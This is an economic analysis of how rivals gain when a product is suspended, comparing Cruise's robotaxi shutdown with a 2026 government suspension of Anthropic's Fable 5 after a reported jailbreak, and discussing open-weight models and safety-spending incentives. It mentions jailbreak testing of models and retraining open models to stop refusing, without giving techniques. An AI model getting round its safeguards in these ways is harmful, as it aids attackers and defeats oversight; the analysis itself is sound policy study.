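Payment data don't record why a customer cancelled, so it is much less clear how many businesses leave a lab over refusals. Many may never cancel, because a firm that pays two labs can send a refused request to the other one. The stricter lab then handles less of the firm's work but still has it as a customer.

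## When a government takes a product off the market

When a government takes a product off the market, even satisfied customers lose it at once, so a rival can gain them even if their opinion of both companies stays the same. By contrast, customers who dislike a lab's refusals or worry about its runaway agents can leave at any time, but most seem to stay.

Suppose a regulator orders company A to stop selling in the earlier example, where A has 60 customers and company B has 40. If half of A's customers accept B's product as a replacement, and B can serve them, B grows from 40 customers to 70. B's market share becomes 100% as soon as A stops selling, even if B gains no customers. The number of new customers B keeps probably depends on how long A is off the market. Most might go back to A after a week, but after a year they will have got used to B.

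A ban can cause contagion too, and if officials go on to hold back B's next product, B could lose more than it gained.

### The end of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and competed with Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran the pedestrian over. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian nearly 20 feet, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has a precarious road ahead*.

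California officials then accused Cruise of not fully disclosing its video of the accident, while Cruise said it had shared all of it, according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*. Cruise lost its permission to operate in California and took all 950 of its driverless cars in the United States off the road. It later emerged that the company had not told federal officials the whole truth either, according to Gazetteer SF.

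A human driver caused the first collision, so Cruise might have received only a short suspension if it had given a full account of what its own car did next. That is a guess, but the dispute over the video clearly made Cruise's position much worse.

Cruise had been growing fast. In July 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told GM's investors that it planned to expand to as many as 14 cities and to reach $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030. By late November Vogt and another co-founder had resigned, and Cruise was planning a slow return.

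Cruise never regained its earlier position. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money that expansion would take and an increasingly competitive market. By then Waymo had operated for about 14 months without Cruise's driverless cars on the road. Part of the competition GM cited was therefore probably the lead Waymo had built in that time. A temporary suspension can become permanent in this way because rivals keep operating.

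### How much of Waymo's growth came from Cruise

Waymo said it was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 in August and 150,000 in October. By April 2025 it had reached 250,000. Most of this growth probably had causes other than Cruise's absence.

These totals cover every city that Waymo served. Waymo was already expanding in several of them when Cruise withdrew. Axios reported in November 2023 that Waymo had begun offering rides through Uber in Phoenix, was gradually adding service in Los Angeles and was testing cars in Austin.

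In San Francisco itself, Waymo was still admitting riders gradually, and it opened the service to everyone there only in June 2024. When a competitor disappears, a company with a waiting list has no spare cars to give more rides, at least at first, so its waiting list gets longer.

Cruise's riders could also account for only a limited part of the increase. Suppose Cruise had been giving 10,000 rides a week (an invented figure) and all its riders moved to Waymo. Their rides would make up a tenth of Waymo's total in August 2024 and a fifteenth in October. Most of the other riders must have come from elsewhere, presumably from human-driven taxis, buses and their own cars. The Gazetteer SF piece describes its writer's acquaintances taking Waymos instead of Ubers or Lyfts.

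Comparing cities would give a better estimate. If Waymo's rides grew faster in the cities Cruise left than in similar cities Cruise never served, Cruise's exit might explain the difference. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because Waymo chooses where to send its cars and may have sent more to the cities Cruise had just left.

The ride numbers could understate Waymo's gain over a longer period. With Cruise gone, Waymo had one fewer competitor to undercut its fares, hire its engineers or sign up partners such as Uber, though this benefit is hard to measure.

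Waymo and other companies tried to distance themselves from Cruise. Axios reported that they generally blamed its troubles on its decision to expand before its technology was ready. Waymo could point to its own slower expansion. It gave its first driverless ride in 2015, tested for another five years before launching a paid service in one Arizona suburb, and took several more years to cover the Phoenix area. People had criticised it for being slow, but in March 2024 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, used the criticism as a selling point. "We took a lot of heat for obeying traffic laws," she told an audience in Austin, according to Axios.

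Marketing researchers recommend this kind of denial because it describes a difference in how the company works. It was also fairly easy to believe, since Waymo had visibly expanded more slowly. Waymo had also been in far fewer incidents, although the companies had to report only limited data. Its studies comparing its cars with human drivers were less persuasive. Safety experts told Axios that both companies' studies relied on limited or skewed data.

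Investors had not given up on the industry either. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, raised $105 million around the time that Cruise's founders left. This suggests that Cruise's failure had not cut off funding for its competitors, though one fundraising round is weak evidence of how much they could have raised without the crash.

Waymo did face some new regulation. A California law passed in 2024 lets police send a formal notice to the maker of a driverless car that breaks traffic rules, starting in July 2026. Cruise had closed by then, so it avoided a rule that Waymo has to follow. Officials still let Waymo keep expanding, even though the Uber and Cruise accidents had made many people more afraid of self-driving cars. Gazetteer SF notes that California approved Waymo's move into Orange County in 2025, shortly after one of its cars killed a well-known San Francisco cat.

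### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Anthropic let only a small number of organisations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to defend their own systems.

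The government issued its order against foreign users three days later because of a reported *jailbreak* (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards). American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to restricted technology as an export, even if the foreigner lives in the United States. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

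The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at the company as saying that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, and did not explain the threat. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The model was offline by about 10 p.m.

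Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that other public models could do what the demonstration showed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

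Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the underlying report after Anthropic shared it, also told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Officials had a different concern, which Anthropic's tests did not fully address. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the concern was how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed more completely, and the harmless demonstration was a warning that they might. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but admitted that someone would probably find one eventually.

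Under the official's reasoning, rivals with weaker models can keep selling and pick up customers, but a rival whose model is as capable as Mythos has to go through the same process.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI began restricting GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and described the restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Sam Altman still said the process was not "optimal". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July as the general release date.

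| Dates (2026) | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On general sale | Not released |
| 13 to 25 June | Suspended | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | Suspended | Approved customers only |
| 1 to 8 July | On general sale | Approved customers only |
| From 9 July | On general sale | On general sale |

Most customers therefore could not replace Fable 5 with Sol while Fable was suspended. They could switch to OpenAI's older models, but they could also stay with Anthropic, because the order let Anthropic keep selling Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest of its range.

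The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

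Fable 5 went back on sale the next day with an extra safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The safeguard also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passes them to Opus 4.8. Some customers had already complained about refusals before the suspension.

### Who reported the flaw

The government learned of the flaw from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so that day.

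This account of the calls comes from people familiar with Amazon, who might want the report to seem casual. Axios says instead that Amazon called officials to share a written report. But Anthropic confirms that the findings came from Amazon's researchers, so there is little doubt about their source.

Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, so Amazon lost business when they went offline, as the Miami Herald reported. It probably had more to lose than to gain from the suspension, which makes sabotage an unlikely motive. Jassy also reportedly told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models were a concern, which he would have had no reason to add if he wanted action against Anthropic alone.

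Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. If any of the unnamed companies sold competing models, they may have had more to gain than Amazon did, but there is no public evidence that a rival lab set out to have Fable 5 banned.

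Reporting a rival to officials pays if the business a company expects to win from the rival is worth more than the expected costs. Officials may turn to the company's own products next, and if it owns part of the rival, it also bears part of the rival's loss. Suppose a lab expects to gain $300 million while its rival's model is suspended, but sees a 30% chance that officials will then hold back its own next model, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected cost is also $300 million, so the lab would expect to break even. If it also owned a tenth of the rival, and the suspension cost the rival $2 billion, it would expect to lose $200 million.

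A company whose models are well below the government's threshold is much less likely to have its own models suspended next, so it has a stronger motive to complain about a leading lab than another leading lab does. OpenAI's public silence about the suspension would fit this reasoning, but companies have many other reasons not to comment on a competitor's dispute with the president.

The jailbreak may also have been only the last of several causes. Herrera and Nolan describe the administration's long-running anger at Anthropic over its contract with the Department of War. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted to do. A rival's complaint would probably be most effective against a company that already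 has enemies in government.

### What businesses spent on Fable 5 and Sol in July

In July, Fable 5 made up 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's sample spent on Anthropic's models, and Sol made up 23% of what they spent on OpenAI's. Ramp estimates that Fable brought in about 75% as much money as Sol. The revenue gap is smaller than the gap in shares because the businesses spent more on Anthropic's models overall, about 1.5 times as much as on OpenAI's, as these figures imply (0.75 × 23 ÷ 11.4).

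Fable earned 75% as much revenue as Sol in July, but it cost about twice as much per token, so it sold only about 37% as many tokens. Sol was on general sale for only 23 of the month's 31 days. Per day of general sale, Fable earned about 56% as much as Sol (0.75 × 23 ÷ 31), ignoring what approved customers spent on Sol before 9 July.

None of these figures measures the effect of the suspension. That would require knowing how much Fable would have sold without it, and Fable had been on sale for only four days, too short a time to establish a normal level of sales. When it returned, its main competitor was about to launch at half the price. If businesses bought little Fable in July, they may have distrusted a product that the government could switch off again, or they may have found it expensive.

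On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, a cheaper model that soon overtook Fable in business spending. Both labs then announced a series of price cuts, and Ramp's index of the price businesses actually pay for a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. The index is far below the price of either flagship because businesses mostly buy cheaper models and cheaper kinds of token. For example, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists Sol's price per million tokens as $0.50 for text stored from an earlier request and $30 for text the model writes. Spending on a model can therefore change a lot when customers change the kind of work they do, even if the number of customers stays the same.

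Until 7 July, Anthropic let subscribers use Fable for up to half of their weekly allowance at no extra charge, so some early use would not have appeared as spending on Fable. Businesses also disliked the 30-day data storage, which limited Fable's adoption. Hammond (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the Trump administration imposed the storage, but Anthropic had described it on 12 June as its own measure for catching jailbreaks.

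Willison (2026) reproduces another set of Ramp's July figures, in which Fable's share is only 8.0%. The ten Anthropic models in that list add up to 63%, so the total seems to include other spending, perhaps on OpenAI's models. Fable's share of that 63% is 12.7%, close to Ramp's 11.4%. Ramp also warns that the businesses in its token data are more technical than its usual sample, so Fable's real share is probably even lower.

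Analysts and investors told Hammond that customers chose models mainly on price and performance, and that political uncertainty had become secondary. This seems right, given how well cheaper models sold. Opus 4.8, which never left the market, had a 28.0% share in Willison's list, more than three times Fable's share.

The suspension's effect is easier to see in June. Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that month, largely because of the government's order, and then recovered. Its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Slash found that Anthropic "retook the lead" in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead on Slash's cards in June. Some customers may have moved spending to OpenAI during the suspension, though OpenAI could have taken the lead before 12 June.

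Few of them seem to have gone elsewhere. The two companies together received 97.5% of AI spending on Slash's cards in June and 97.8% in July, and Ramp found that use of platforms offering open-weight models had risen only modestly since January.

July's figures give a rough upper limit on OpenAI's gain. If Fable had been missing all month and its customers had spent the same money at OpenAI, OpenAI's model revenue in the sample would have risen by about 17% (0.75 × 23%). If they had instead bought the same number of tokens at Sol's lower price, revenue would have risen by about 9%. The real gain in June was probably much smaller, because Anthropic's other models were on general sale and Sol was not. Anthropic's adoption rate rose by 1.4 points that month, while OpenAI's stayed level.

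### Why a short absence helped rivals less

Fable 5 was off the market for less than three weeks, while Cruise's driverless service was off for more than a year before GM gave up on it, which gave Waymo time to build more cars and open in new areas. If Cruise had returned after three weeks, Waymo would have gained almost nothing, because it could not have added many cars by then. But an AI lab with spare chips can take on a rival's customers the same day, so even a rival's short suspension could help the lab.

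The two companies' customers also had different options. When Cruise withdrew, its riders could no longer buy anything from it. They could wait for access to Waymo or go back to taxis with drivers, which worked just as well for most trips. Anthropic lost only one of its many products, so a business could move its work to Opus 4.8 without signing a new contract or sending its data to another company. OpenAI would have had a much better chance to win customers if the government order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

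The order may also have hurt other American AI companies, in a way that one state's ban on robotaxis could not hurt other robotaxi companies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A European company worried about losing access has no reason to move from Anthropic to OpenAI, which is subject to the same government. It would have to find a supplier outside the United States or run a model on its own computers. There is no good figure for how many companies did either.

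### What rivals could learn about candour

Cruise's fall gave its competitors a strong reason to be honest with regulators. After an accident, a company can expect officials to obtain the video eventually, and an incomplete account makes them question the whole company rather than just one car. Waymo does not seem to have fully learned this lesson. After the cat's death, according to Gazetteer SF, video contradicted the company's claim that the animal had darted under the car as it pulled away. Waymo kept its permits, perhaps because the accident killed a cat and not a person, or because the company was by then too established to remove easily.

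Anthropic's case is less clear, because nobody accused it of hiding the jailbreak. It had told the government several times about the planned release, and officials had not objected. It had also said publicly that no safeguards were perfect. Its attitude angered officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, and that the company was "overly confident".

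Anthropic's earlier dealings with the government over Mythos may have hurt it more. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations to receive access, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more and told officials afterwards instead of asking them first. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked.

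OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before launching GPT-5.6. It called the limited release the strongest path to wider availability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's suspension, or it may just have been responding to the president's executive order, which invited labs to give the government up to 30 days' early access. Sales were restricted for about two weeks, only a few days less than Fable 5's suspension, but OpenAI's customers did not lose anything they were already using.

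A lab could also draw a worse lesson, that it should reveal less about its models. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public, and officials then treated Mythos as the level above which a model needed their approval. A competitor might hope to avoid needing approval for longer by keeping quiet about its own model's abilities. Labs might also become more reluctant to let business partners test their models, since Amazon's findings reached the Treasury Secretary within days of the release.

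Anthropic took the opposite approach, at least in public. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, invited outside researchers to report new jailbreaks in Fable 5, and began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other available tools. If officials had used that criterion in June and accepted Anthropic's tests, the flaw Amazon found would have scored very low.

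## Open-weight models as refuge and as source of risk

Every customer lost Fable 5 on the same night because Anthropic controlled every copy. Fable 5 is a *closed model*, which customers can use only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers. If a government orders the developer to stop offering the model, companies that already have a copy can keep using it.

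### What an open model protects customers from

A developer can change a closed model without telling its customers, whereas a downloaded open-weight model stays the same until its user changes it. Goldman (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited how useful the model was for AI research and dropped the policy a day later.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also keep its data there. Anthropic's policy of storing Fable users' data for 30 days conflicted with Microsoft's standard of storing none. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft therefore removed Fable 5 from the models its staff could choose in its internal Copilot tool, though it still offered the model to customers. Fortune (2026) reports that businesses also like open-weight models because they cost less, are easier to adapt, and make it less likely that a supplier will use the business's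 data to train a competing product.

The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many companies pay a host to run one for them. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer can switch hosts and keep the model if one host breaks down or raises its prices. But the host receives the customer's data, and a government can order hosts to drop a model. A company can avoid both risks only by running its own copy.

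The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) called coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu an "instant second source" for businesses that had lost Fable 5. In manufacturing, a second source supplies the same part as the first. A different AI model is a looser substitute, because a company has to test its software again before relying on the new model.

Open models also carry political risks. The Information points out that the US government would find it hard to stop companies from using them unless those companies do business with the government. But the most capable open models come from China, and Fortune (2026) warned in July that Western companies using them risk their reputations and that Washington might cut off American firms' access to them.

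An open model also does little for a customer who fears what AI agents might do. A company that replaced OpenAI's agents with open-weight ones after the Hugging Face break-in would no longer depend on OpenAI's precautions, but it would have to supply its own.

### Plans to switch after the suspension

In June, many people expected the suspension to push customers towards open models. Developers and executives told The Information that building on Fable 5 had hurt them. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including open Chinese models.

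Some of this interest was older than the suspension. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) quotes Yash Patel, who runs the AI company Applied Compute, as saying he had heard more in the past month from companies that wanted to avoid depending on one supplier than in the whole previous year. The article came out five days after the order, so most of that month came before it. The European Commission had also published its plan for technological independence on 3 June (Fortune, 2026). Not everyone seeking an alternative wanted an open model. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences.

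Investors seemed to expect open models to gain. Shares in Z.ai, the Chinese lab also known as Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas, rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order. But Z.ai had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and an event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. 李 reports that shares in Chinese open-source AI companies as a group rose sharply that day. That is consistent with a common cause, such as the suspension, though GLM-5.2 might have raised investors' interest in the whole group.

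### What customers actually used

Three sources give figures for open or Chinese models before and after the order. Ramp counts businesses that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer access to hundreds of models, including open-weight ones. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers requests that companies' software sends to AI models through Vercel's service. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* covers OpenRouter.

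| Measure | Source | Before the suspension | June 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for model-serving platforms | Ramp | 4.5% (January) | 5.8% | 6.1% (July), 6.4% (August) |
| Open-weight models' share of tokens | Vercel | 11% (April) | 29% | – |
| Chinese models' token volume, with March as 1 | Sacra | 1 (March) | – | 7 (August) |

Ramp's figure rose by about 0.25 points a month between January and June, and by about 0.3 points in each of the next two months. The difference is small enough to be due to rounding. Ramp thinks its measure overstates the use of open models, because the platforms also sell closed ones. But the measure misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

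The jump at Vercel is much larger, but it is measured from April, two months before the suspension. Open models don't seem to have taken much work away from closed ones there either. Vercel's total token volume grew by 29% in June. Even if open models' share was still 11% in May and the whole rise came in June, the volume of other models grew by about 3% (0.71 × 1.29 ÷ 0.89). The result is clearer for spending, which rose by 27% overall. Open models received under 4% of the total, so spending on other models rose by at least 22%.

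On OpenRouter, Chinese models were ahead well before the suspension. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that by mid-April, Chinese labs with open-weight models had more than half of the token volume it tracked. Gordon reports that the four most-used models in the week of the suspension came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, but most of that week preceded the order. Sacra attributes the growth since March to developers who replaced expensive models with cheaper ones for easier tasks.

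The price gap could explain much of this growth even without a suspension. Gordon reports that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March, which is good enough for many jobs. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that experimenting with GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 was letting the company use more AI without spending more.

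Cheap closed models gained from the same pressure. In its August update, Ramp found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series were driving the growth in volume. Some businesses had set company-wide defaults that reduced use of the most expensive models.

The businesses on model-serving platforms do not appear to have left Anthropic, since 93.2% of them also paid it. They also spend heavily on AI. Their median spending in June was $248 per employee, about 23 times the $10.59 for all businesses that buy AI. According to Ramp, first-time buyers were still choosing American suppliers in July.

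Open models therefore probably did not gain the most from the suspension, at least financially. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $18 billion between May and July. By late August, OpenAI's had risen by 35% since the start of the quarter, helped by GPT-5.6, according to a *Financial Times* story that Willison quotes. Those rises had many causes, but they make a large shift of spending to open models unlikely. The claim that open models gained the most may look better in a few years, since a government that decided in June to depend less on American labs could take that long to build an alternative.

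### Who takes the blame for misuse

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer is an obvious party to hold responsible, because it trained the model, ran it and could have refused the request. xAI was in that position when Grok produced nearly nude images of real people. With an open-weight model, one company may train the model, another may remove its safeguards, a third may host it and a user may ask it for something harmful, so each can blame the others.

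In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made fake nude images of real women and girls. The sites relied on altered versions of open-source image generators, but the suit did not target the generators' original developers.

Meta fared worse that November, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce those terms in China, and the headline still named Llama. A developer may get more of the blame when the public knows it but not the user.

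Most official action against the Chinese lab DeepSeek targeted the company's own service. DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and its app soon topped the American download chart. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data that month. In February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. The security company Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chats. A business that ran R1 on its own computers avoided these problems because it sent DeepSeek no data.

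Other findings applied to the model wherever it ran. Cisco used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful requests on R1, which blocked none of them. Weak safeguards were evidently not limited to open models, since OpenAI's closed GPT-4o failed 86% of the time in the same test, though OpenAI's o1-preview failed only 26% of the time.

Software developers kept using DeepSeek and other Chinese open models despite these findings. According to Codesota, Chinese open-weight labs' share of its OpenRouter total rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to April 2026. In June, DeepSeek handled 22.6% of the tokens on Vercel's service, the third-largest share.

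DeepSeek also led Ramp's list of trending software suppliers that month, according to WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026). That article appeared four days before the order against Anthropic, so the suspension can't explain the ranking. Some of the American firms counted in the ranking paid DeepSeek directly and so sent their prompts to its own service, the practice that had worried regulators. The list mostly reflects new trials, not market share. The bans may well have reduced use in government offices, which these figures hardly cover.

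### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale with an extra safeguard, every user got the safeguard at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version and ask hosts to remove the old one, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. People who want to misuse the model have the most reason to keep the old copy. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer usually can't see what people do with their own copies, so it may never learn about most of the misuse.

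A developer that can't recall its model after release has more reason to test it thoroughly beforehand. But other pressures on the developer are weaker. A government can't force it to recall the model either. The developer also earns nothing from people who run free copies, so it loses nothing directly when they stop.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to study a related problem, in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses and only the businesses pay for accidents such as bad advice. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because the businesses will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. But it may invest too little, because the fee gives it only part of the benefit.

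If the businesses could download the AI model for free, there would be no fee to raise, so the developer would lose that reason to invest in safety. The businesses could still make their own copies safer, but in Tsoy's model each business's work protects only itself, while the developer's work protects all of them. The analysis covers fairly minor errors and leaves out catastrophes, where the harm to society could exceed the harm to the developer by much more.

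Developers of open models do have something to lose. A scandal over a free model could hurt DeepSeek's sales of access to its own service, or Z.ai's share price, which had risen by more than 800% between January and mid-June.

### The advantage of having less reputation to lose

A newcomer may be able to compete with weaker safeguards because a scandal would harm it less. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) works out how much this helps, using a model with an established company and a newcomer. Each wants to give the most useful answers, but suffers reputational damage if its answers are too far from the safest ones. The established company has a stricter limit because regulation often demands more of developers that use a lot of computing power, and because the public has more chances to discover faults in a product with more users.

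Each company trains a simple statistical model, a linear regression, on a set of examples. It labels a fraction *α* of them with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest answer. With unlimited data, the trained model's answers are a weighted average of the two, with weight *α* on the useful one. If *L* is the average squared distance between the useful and the safe answers, then:

safety violation = *α*² × *L*

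performance loss = (1 − *α*)² × *L*

If the company's limit on safety violations is *τ*, the largest *α* it can choose is √(*τ*/*L*). Its performance loss is then (√*L* − √*τ*)², and more data can't reduce it.

In the simplest version, the newcomer has no safety limit and labels every example with the useful answer, so its only errors come from having too little data. With *N* examples, its loss is roughly 1/*N*^0.34, where 0.34 is an estimate from real language models. It matches the established company when *N* is about (1/*L*)^2.94, where *L* is the established company's performance loss. This number is finite, so a newcomer with limited data can match even a company with unlimited data.

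Suppose *L* is 1 and the established company has to use safe answers for 10% of its examples. Its loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If a scandal at another large lab leads the public to expect more of all large labs, and the share of safe answers has to rise to 20%, the loss becomes 0.04. The newcomer then needs only about 1/59 as much data as before (4^2.94 is about 59). A scandal that affects expectations of all large labs could therefore benefit small ones.

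The newcomer's advantage also depends on how much data the established company has. If the established company has little, the newcomer needs about as much, and its looser limit hardly helps. When the established company has more, a tenfold increase in its data multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by only about 5.6. Beyond a certain point, more data for the established company does not increase that amount at all.

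A newcomer with a safety limit can still catch up if its limit is looser, but the amount of data it needs rises quickly as the two limits get closer. Halving the gap multiplies that amount by about 8 when the gap is wide and by about 15 when it is narrower. A regulator who holds newcomers to nearly the same standard would therefore remove most of their advantage, but would also make it harder for them to enter.

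Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that newcomers face less scrutiny, and recent events only partly support this. DeepSeek was new to most of the public in January 2025, yet regulators acted within days. But the American open-model developer Reflection AI has been pressing the Trump administration for lighter rules on open models, arguing that they are less advanced than closed ones. That argument gets weaker as open models improve. The Information cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that models from companies such as Z.ai had matched Mythos in some cybersecurity abilities.

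The result also requires safety and usefulness to conflict. If research brings the safe answer closer to the useful one, *L* shrinks and so does the newcomer's advantage. Newcomers in the model win by performing better, but open models have so far won work mainly by being cheaper. Because the model leaves out prices, it can explain why a small lab might choose weaker safeguards, but not why Coinbase tried GLM-5.2.

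### Whether open models make closed labs more careful

Supporters of open models can argue that a lab takes more care when its customers can leave. After the break-ins of July 2026, a business that distrusted both leading labs could at least run an open-weight model under its own control. Even customers who stay can benefit from having that option. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed labs can charge, even if the open models don't win market share. They could also influence other terms, such as how long a lab stores data or whether it tells customers about hidden limits. Outside researchers can also examine released weights without the developer's permission, and may find faults that the developer missed.

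Open-weight models can also add risk, because customers can switch to them to escape a lab's safeguards as well as its carelessness. Anthropic stored Fable users' data to catch jailbreaks and lost some of Microsoft's use as a result. There is no sign that Microsoft's staff switched to an open-weight model, but a company with the same objection easily could. If a jailbreak harms someone else, the customer who avoided the storage rule bears none of that harm. Lower prices may also leave labs with less money for testing.

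A closed lab's caution also achieves less when an open model can do the same thing. A criminal whom Fable 5 refuses could try GLM-5.2. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it defended Fable 5 by showing that other public models could find the same software flaws. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was nevertheless the only major lab not to have signed an open letter on open weights by late July.

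Which argument is right probably depends on who would be harmed. Customers notice when a product disappears or leaks their data, so competition from open models should make closed labs more careful to avoid both. Customers also notice refusals, but they rarely notice when a safeguard prevents an attack on someone else, so the same competition should make it harder for a lab to keep safeguards that mainly protect people other than its customers.

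So far this pressure seems modest, because open models have mostly been used for cheap and easy tasks, while the disputed safeguards were on the most capable closed models. But DeepSeek estimated that it was only three to six months behind those models. If that is right, restricting closed models might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

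## When a rival's incident makes safety more profitable

Even a lab that cared only about profit would spend something on safety, because an incident can drive away customers and lead to fines and lawsuits. A simple economic model shows how a rival's incident could change how much the lab spends.

Suppose a lab spends *s* million dollars on safety, and its chance of an incident, *p*(*s*), falls as it spends more. An incident costs the lab *L* and costs its rivals *R* in total. *R* is contagion minus substitution, so it is positive when rivals lose business and negative when they gain it. The lab wants to minimise its own cost:

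lab's cost = *s* + *p*(*s*) × *L*

The industry as a whole would do best by minimising a different sum:

industry's cost = *s* + *p*(*s*) × (*L* + *R*)

Let *p*(*s*) be 0.2e^(−*s*) and *L* be 100 (both invented). A lab that spends nothing on safety then has a 20% chance of an incident, and each extra million dollars cuts the remaining chance by 63%. The lab should stop when another dollar spent on safety reduces expected losses by a dollar, which happens when 20e^(−*s*) = 1, so *s* is the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.00.

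| Who chooses | *R* | Best spending ($ million) | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Any value | 3.00 | 1.0% |
| The industry, under contagion | 50 | 3.40 | 0.7% |
| The industry, under substitution | −50 | 2.30 | 2.0% |

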